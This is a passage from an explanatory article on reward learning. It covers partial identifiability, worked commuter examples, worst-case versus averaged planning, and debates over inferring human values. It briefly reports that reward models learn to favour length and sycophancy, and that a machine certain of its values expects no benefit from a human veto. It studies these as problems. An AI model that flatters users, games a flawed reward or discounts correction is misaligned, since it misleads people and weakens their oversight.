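where p is the probability of preferring the first answer. This is the same formula as for the commuter's choice between train and bus. A change in the weights is invisible if it is perpendicular to d in every comparison. If both answers are always in English, the comparisons contain no information about the value of answering in another language.

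High correlations between features may be a more common problem. Suppose better answers are usually longer, so that quality and length have a correlation of 0.98 across the comparisons, like area and rooms in the tenant's flats. Suppose also that people care only about quality, with a weight of 0.4. After 1,000 near-even comparisons, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is 0.63, so weights of 0.2 on quality and 0.2 on length would fit almost as well. Both sets of weights predict the same preferences for typical answers, but training a language model to score highly changes which answers it produces. An answer that is one unit worse and three units longer is worth 0.4 less to people, but a reward model with the equal weights scores it 0.4 higher.

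Training can therefore push the language model into the region where the reward model is least reliable. Yang and colleagues report that reward models learn to favour length and sycophancy (flattering the user). They split the reward model's features into a part that predicts preferences, which they keep as small as possible, and a part from which training removes any information about preferences. In their tests on mathematics and dialogue, this made the scores less sensitive to length and sycophancy and improved the language models trained with those scores.

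The split cannot resolve an exact degeneracy, though. If length and quality always went together in the comparisons, a compact set of features could include either one and predict equally well. Developers could learn more from comparisons between long bad answers and short good ones.

### Inferring a language model's own objective

The same mathematics can run in the other direction, from a trained language model to the reward behind its training. Developers usually maximise the expected score minus a penalty, κ times the divergence from the original model π₀. If the training fully succeeds, the new model π satisfies

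$$r(x,y) = \kappa \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \kappa \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. An observer who can calculate both models' probabilities therefore learns the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, apart from the scale κ. The prompt-dependent constant is again free.

Real training stops before reaching this optimum, and the equation holds only if the reward and penalty had the assumed form. The equation also describes the scores used in training, which may not predict what the model will do on a new kind of task.

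To predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment, an observer needs to know its beliefs as well as its rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how an agent that acts on an internal model of the world may behave in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so narrowing them would take other evidence or stronger assumptions. The commuter with a mistaken belief about the timetable is a simple example, since an observer who fitted every past choice still predicted the wrong response to a faster train.

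### Acting on the rewards that remain

Suppose a machine has watched the commuter choose between the train and the bus at the original fares, and now has to book a journey. It can book the train, a coach or a taxi. Compared with the bus, the train saves 20 minutes and costs 3 dollars more, the coach saves 40 minutes and costs 8 dollars more, and the taxi saves 60 minutes and costs 20 dollars more. Three sets of weights on a minute and a dollar fit the observed choices equally well. The machine's prior gives the first set 80% probability and the other two 10% each. The table shows how much better each option is than the bus.

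| Option | Weights 0.025 and 0 | Weights 0.1 and 0.5 | Weights 0.175 and 1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 1.5 | −4 | −9.5 | −0.15 | −9.5 |
| Coach | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.7 | −1 |
| Train | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A machine that plans with the most probable weights books the taxi. One that averages over the posterior books the coach, and one that maximises worst-case utility books the train. The commuter's true weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so the train is the best choice and the taxi is a bad mistake.

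A point estimate is the simplest to use but hides the uncertainty along the null direction. Averaging accounts for this uncertainty, and with linear utilities it leads to the same choice as planning with the average weights. But the three sets of weights fit the record equally well, so their probabilities come entirely from the prior, and the machine would book something else if those probabilities were different.

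*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes the worst-case approach. It measures how much performance a system can lose in its application because the data do not identify the reward, then maximises performance under the worst reward in the feasible set. It also develops an algorithm for judging which of two policies a person would prefer, with guarantees on the data and computation needed. In an unchanged environment with a known softmax agent, this comparison is easy because the first policy's value minus the second's is the same under every reward that fits the data. In a new environment, the difference may vary across the feasible set. If its lowest value is above zero, the first policy is better under every reward that fits.

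The worst case depends heavily on which rewards are in the set, but not on probabilities. If the weight on a dollar could be any positive number, with the weight on a minute adjusted to fit the record, the worst case for the coach or taxi would have no lower limit. The train would be safe because its advantage over the bus is the combination of weights that the record determines. A cautious machine would therefore repeat familiar choices, and a commuter who did not care about money would get 1 unit less utility than from taking the taxi.

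The machine could also ask the commuter before booking. If it learned the weights, it would book the taxi in the first case and the train in the others, for an average of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. That is 0.6 more than the coach gives, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the commuter is less than 0.6. To choose between the coach and the train, the machine needs to learn only whether the commuter would pay another 5 dollars to save another 20 minutes, not both weights. Asking about the original train and bus fares again would be useless, because the answer depends only on the combination of weights that the machine has already learned.

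### Disagreements about value learning

Steinhardt and Evans name Stuart Russell as the most notable proponent of using inverse reinforcement learning to give machines human values. Russell argues that a machine should stay uncertain about what people want, because this gives it a reason to ask and to accept correction. In the commuter example, suppose the machine can propose the taxi and let the commuter veto it and take the bus. The machine estimates that proposing the taxi is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, whereas booking it without asking is worth −0.15. If the machine were certain that the commuter did not care about money, it would expect no benefit from the veto.

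Null directions strengthen this argument, since observing more of the same behaviour can never remove the uncertainty along them. But a machine that sets the free parameters by convention and then treats the chosen values as known will have no reason to ask. The benefit of a veto also depends on the person using it well. For example, a commuter who did not notice the taxi's price would not veto the mistake.

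Others point out that many systems only have to predict or copy people. Skalse and Abate accept that imitation does not require knowing the true preferences, and Steinhardt and Evans note that developers can aim directly for a good policy without inferring a reward. But Steinhardt and Evans add that machines and people often have different actions available, and that a policy is hard to transfer even between similar tasks, such as driving a car in the 1930s and controlling a self-driving car.

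High accuracy can also be misleading when a system has to do more than predict. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that knows about the goal but makes small errors about how the person pursues it may predict less accurately. The second system would probably be more useful for helping the person, since the first might provide more boring tasks.

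A more basic problem is that behaviour may never be enough to determine what someone values. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inferences about a woman who has nine days to do a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed she planned optimally, apart from random noise, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the work. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability. Even deciding what counts as a choice requires an assumption. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, it is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values.

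Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove all such errors from a model of human behaviour, except in very narrow domains. If the observer assumes nothing about how values lead to actions, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every reward function is in the feasible set. The worst-case rule is then useless, because every action is terrible under some reward function, and averaging depends entirely on the prior. Asking people what they value does not help either, because their answers are more behaviour that the observer has to interpret.

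But people normally make assumptions when they reason about each other, and weak assumptions can be enough for a particular decision. If the machine assumes that the commuter follows the softmax rule and would rather save money than waste it, it can infer from the record that the coach is at most 1 unit better than the bus. Inferring that the train is better than the coach would also require knowing that the weight on a dollar is more than 0.25.
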